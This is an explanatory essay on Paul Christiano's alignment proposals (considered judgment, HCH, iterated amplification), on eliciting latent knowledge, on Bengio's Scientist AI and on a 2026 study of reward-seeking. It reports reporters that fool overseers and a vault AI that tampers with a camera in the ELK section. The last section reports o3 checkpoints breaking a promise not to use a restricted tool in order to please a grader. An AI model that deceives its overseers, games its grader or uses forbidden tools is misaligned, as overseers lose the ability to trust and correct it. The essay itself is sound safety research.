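Christiano was most troubled by the possibility that people might be unable to understand good plans. An AI might describe the world with concepts that have no human equivalent. Often people could still check the process that produced a plan, even if they could not follow every step. In the worst case, they could understand neither the plan nor the process, could not tell in advance whether the plan was safe, and could get no help from any AI whose reasoning was easier to follow. He thought this unlikely but had no compelling argument against it.

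## Attempts to build the question-answerer instead of assuming it

Christiano also looked for ways to train a question-answerer from the answers of real people. Human judgment remains the standard, as in *Safe AI from question-answering*, but developers have to collect it. A real person can think about a question for only a few days, so in Christiano's designs the person can consult the answerer itself, which supplies the rest of the thinking.

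### Considered judgment

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. The person can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and can also call a function J that immediately answers any other question. Let R_J(Q) be the answer the person settles on. J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J(Q) = R_J(Q) for every question Q.

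The function J gives the same answers that a person would give with J to consult. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists, as long as it may answer partly at random.

Suppose the question is whether White can win from some chess position. The person lists White's legal moves, asks J about the position after each one, and answers yes if White wins in any of them. The person judges a position unaided only when the game is over. If J is right about those final positions, it is also right about the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the start of the game. The combined answers amount to a search that nobody could carry out alone, though each person does only a little work.

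The equation also has bad solutions. If the person puts Q to J and copies the answer, every function satisfies the equation. Christiano imagined a "virus", an answer that leads whoever reads it to give that same answer to their own question. He thought this extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply with the virus. He also expected people to check their reasoning closely enough to remove errors faster than they introduced them. If they couldn't, he would restrict J to questions that break down into simpler ones without ever leading back to an earlier question.

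In Christiano's program, the powerful predictor computes J(Q) by predicting what would follow Q in the log of questions and answers. The person works out a new answer, with J's help, for only about 1% of questions, so ten thousand questions would require about a hundred human answers. If the predictor is perfect, J equals R_J.

### From bootstrapping to HCH

Bootstrapping, which uses a weak trusted system to help oversee a slightly stronger one, removes the need to start with a powerful predictor. Christiano applied it to his approval-directed agent in *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. When Arthur proposes an action, Hugh can consult another instance of Arthur before rating it. Hugh oversees that instance too, again with Arthur's help. The program collects ratings from the real Hugh only some of the time and trains a model of his judgment on them. Arthur is little help at first, so the early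 ratings are roughly Hugh's own, but Hugh and Arthur together become a better overseer as Arthur improves.

The same idea, applied to questions, leads to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of people who answer questions by putting subquestions to copies of the same tree. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. If developers keep training M to imitate Amp(M), M tends toward HCH, the model for which M = Amp(M). This equation is the one for considered judgment with M in place of J. Reaching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

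HCH is attractive because it consists entirely of people, whose instructions the developers control. Hubinger noted that the people might still carry out a harmful policy, deliberately or by accident. A tree of people might also be unable to reproduce flashes of insight, or to solve problems that depend on them.

### The 2018 experiment

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a human who is helped by copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the new model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested it at OpenAI on five algorithmic puzzles. They ran four processes at the same time, with an expert H and a model X:

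1. H splits a question into subquestions, X answers them, and H combines the answers. The program records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the question.

In one puzzle, a permutation rearranges 64 items, and X has to say where a given item ends up after k rearrangements. For k = 13, H asks X where the item is after six, asks where an item starting from there would be after six more, and looks up the last step. An untrained X gives useless answers, but H can work out two or three rearrangements without X by looking up single steps. Once X has learned to do that, H and X can work out four to seven together, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 63.

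| Puzzle | How H splits a question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a permutation k times | Do about half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable defined by other variables | Evaluate the other variables first | 6,000 |
| Find the label of a tree in a forest | Move toward the labelled vertex and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
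| Add up a function over a pattern with wildcards | Fill the first wildcard with 0 and with 1, then add | 10,000 |

X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed only thousands of calls to H, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training, because splitting a question is easier to learn than solving it.

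The experiment shows that the training can be stable even though X is imitating a system that keeps changing. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, it provides no evidence that people can split up real problems, because H was a hand-written algorithm and not a person. They chose training questions that covered the subquestions H would ask, which developers would have to arrange themselves in a realistic setting.

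Errors could also build up. X was always less accurate than the system it imitated, and that system needs several correct subanswers for each answer. Suppose each round of imitation adds an error rate of 0.1%, and each answer depends on two subanswers, either of which spoils it if wrong. Over the five stages of the permutation puzzle, the error rate would grow from 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%. By the tenth stage, the same arithmetic would allow an error on every question.

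*Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's later plans that he endorsed as a reasonable representation, lists "reliability amplification" as a possible remedy. This combines several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote among eleven copies is right almost 99% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting doesn't correct.

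### Yudkowsky's and Taylor's criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, doubted that a system made of well-meaning parts would itself be well-meaning. He imagined good people each operating one element of a computer. If none of them understands what the whole machine is computing, their goodness has no influence on it. He asked how helpers who know only arithmetic, and each have one day in which they might learn some algebra, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected they could do so only by running an AI whose reasoning none of them understood.

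Christiano replied that he was not assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that added ability without introducing the pressures. He accepted that the original problem would return if the combined system began optimizing for something harmful. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and that experiments could settle it. The 2018 puzzles could not settle it because everyone already knew how to break them down.

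Yudkowsky also argued that the safety of the method depends on how exact the imitation is. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but producing one might take a dangerously powerful AI. An imperfect copy could differ from the person in ways that nobody could detect from its answers. He compared this to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also secretly sends phone signals, which would not be exposed by testing whether it solves the cube. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He was counting on a stronger overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning, and on ways to find rare failures before they happened. He said he would largely give up hope if either proved impossible.

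Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, made a more methodological criticism of ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification, in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. She found each part plausible but saw no way to prove that any of them worked. A proof would need a formal model of how humans reason with limited time, and no existing model was adequate. ALBA also covered only AI systems whose ability comes from learning. Taylor pointed out that humans reason as well as learn, so ALBA could not account for the people it relied on.

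Christiano replied that learning was the main source of ability in powerful AI and posed the hardest safety problem. He expected to end up with plausible empirical assumptions and very good evidence for them, but no formal proof.

A commenter then asked how anyone could know that a practical substitute for deliberation would reach the conclusions people would reach under ideal conditions. Christiano answered that it did not have to, and that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. This is a large retreat from acting on the user's final verdict, but it makes the problem more manageable because people can observe whether they are still in control.

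### Whether a model reports what it knows

People need accurate information about what an AI is doing to stay in control of it. Under the plan in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a stronger overseer questions the model at random about its reasons and penalizes suspicious answers. The FAQ says nothing guarantees that the answers will match the model's actual reasoning. It predicts that honesty will be the easiest way to pass, much as keeping honest books is easier than falsifying them for a company with thorough auditors.

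*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines how this could fail. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To forecast the camera image correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The aim is to train a "reporter", an additional part of the model that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

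The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays accurate on hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training, because they give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, so it reports the theft. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe. If people make even a few mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

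A perfect human simulator would satisfy the competence assumption in *Safe AI from question-answering*, because it would be right exactly as often as the human. Christiano's guarantee would still hold, but any knowledge the model had beyond the human's would go unused. The consequences are worse in the vault example, because the AI searches through many plans for one that looks good and may well find one that fools people.

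Christiano and his coauthors looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. One person proposed a method, and another tried to describe a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one proposal from a public contest, which uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could pass this test by changing a trivial detail of its answers when the diamond is stolen, while still answering that the diamond is safe. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Center was still looking for a way to tell a forecast of a safe diamond from a forecast of a tampered camera.

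### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a question-answerer whose training is meant to make it honest. It has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It has no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

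*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design more formally. Before training, software rewrites ordinary text as records of who claimed what. A web page stating that a drug is safe becomes evidence that somebody made this claim, and the predictor still has to estimate whether the drug is safe. This separation is meant to address the same confusion as that between the human simulator and the direct translator. But a label alone does not make the model treat "the drug is safe" as a statement about the drug. Bengio and his coauthors accept that the rest of the data has to determine the meaning, and they list requirements for the rewriting software but do not supply a finished algorithm.

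Training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after somebody uses its answers, so the predictor has no direct incentive to steer events. Bengio and his coauthors prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that a predictor could get a harmful plan past the guardrail only by underestimating the danger on many related questions. If a plan needed 50 such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 50 would be 10^−50.

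However, errors with a common cause are not independent. The malign-prior argument against Christiano's design describes one possible cause, a single short program that answers accurately until an important decision arrives. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favor them. It also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and hazards that are not evident from the data. The proof therefore does not cover a single disastrous error, which is also the main weakness of Christiano's theorem.

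In both Scientist AI and Christiano's agent, ordinary, inspectable code controls how the answers are used. Christiano's code uses answers about which action the user would choose, whereas the Scientist AI guardrail uses estimates of how likely an action is to cause a specified harm. These estimates are much easier to make and to check, but somebody has to specify the harms in advance.

The surrounding code also has to handle forecasts that affect what they predict. If a trusted system publishes a 90% chance of a bank run, it may cause one, while a forecast of 5% may keep depositors calm, so either forecast could turn out to be accurate. The predictor only estimates what would happen if the system published a given number. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the code that decides what to publish must then choose between the forecasts. Considered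 judgment has a similar difficulty, since several functions J may satisfy its equation.

The 2026 paper argues for a design but does not test a trained system. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method falls short in theory and practice, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. The second objection matters more now that Bengio wants to build agents too. Introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said Bengio believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also said critics worry that it would arrive too late to matter, given the pace and cost of frontier AI. The proof covers only dangers that arise within the predictor, so an agent built around it would need a further safety argument.

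### Models that learn to please the grader

AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, usually with an automated grader that scores the model's outputs. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards one behavior and that users or developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy does what it thinks the grader rewards, the model is "reward-seeking".

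The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

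Tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed the same trend on average. The models increasingly sided with the grader, while their preferences among users, developers and a fictional EU law changed much less. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

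This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking. But the figures are not from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, and most of the tests involved coding. Højmark and colleagues also could not rule out that some feature of the invented documents favored one party.

Reward-seeking is not in itself a problem for Christiano's plans, since his reinforcement-learning proposal assumes a learner that maximizes its reward. The new test cannot check his more optimistic assumption, that the learner treats each episode separately, because it gives the same result for a model that aims for a high score now and for one that seeks approval now to gain influence later. Further training may not separate them either, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well whatever its motive.
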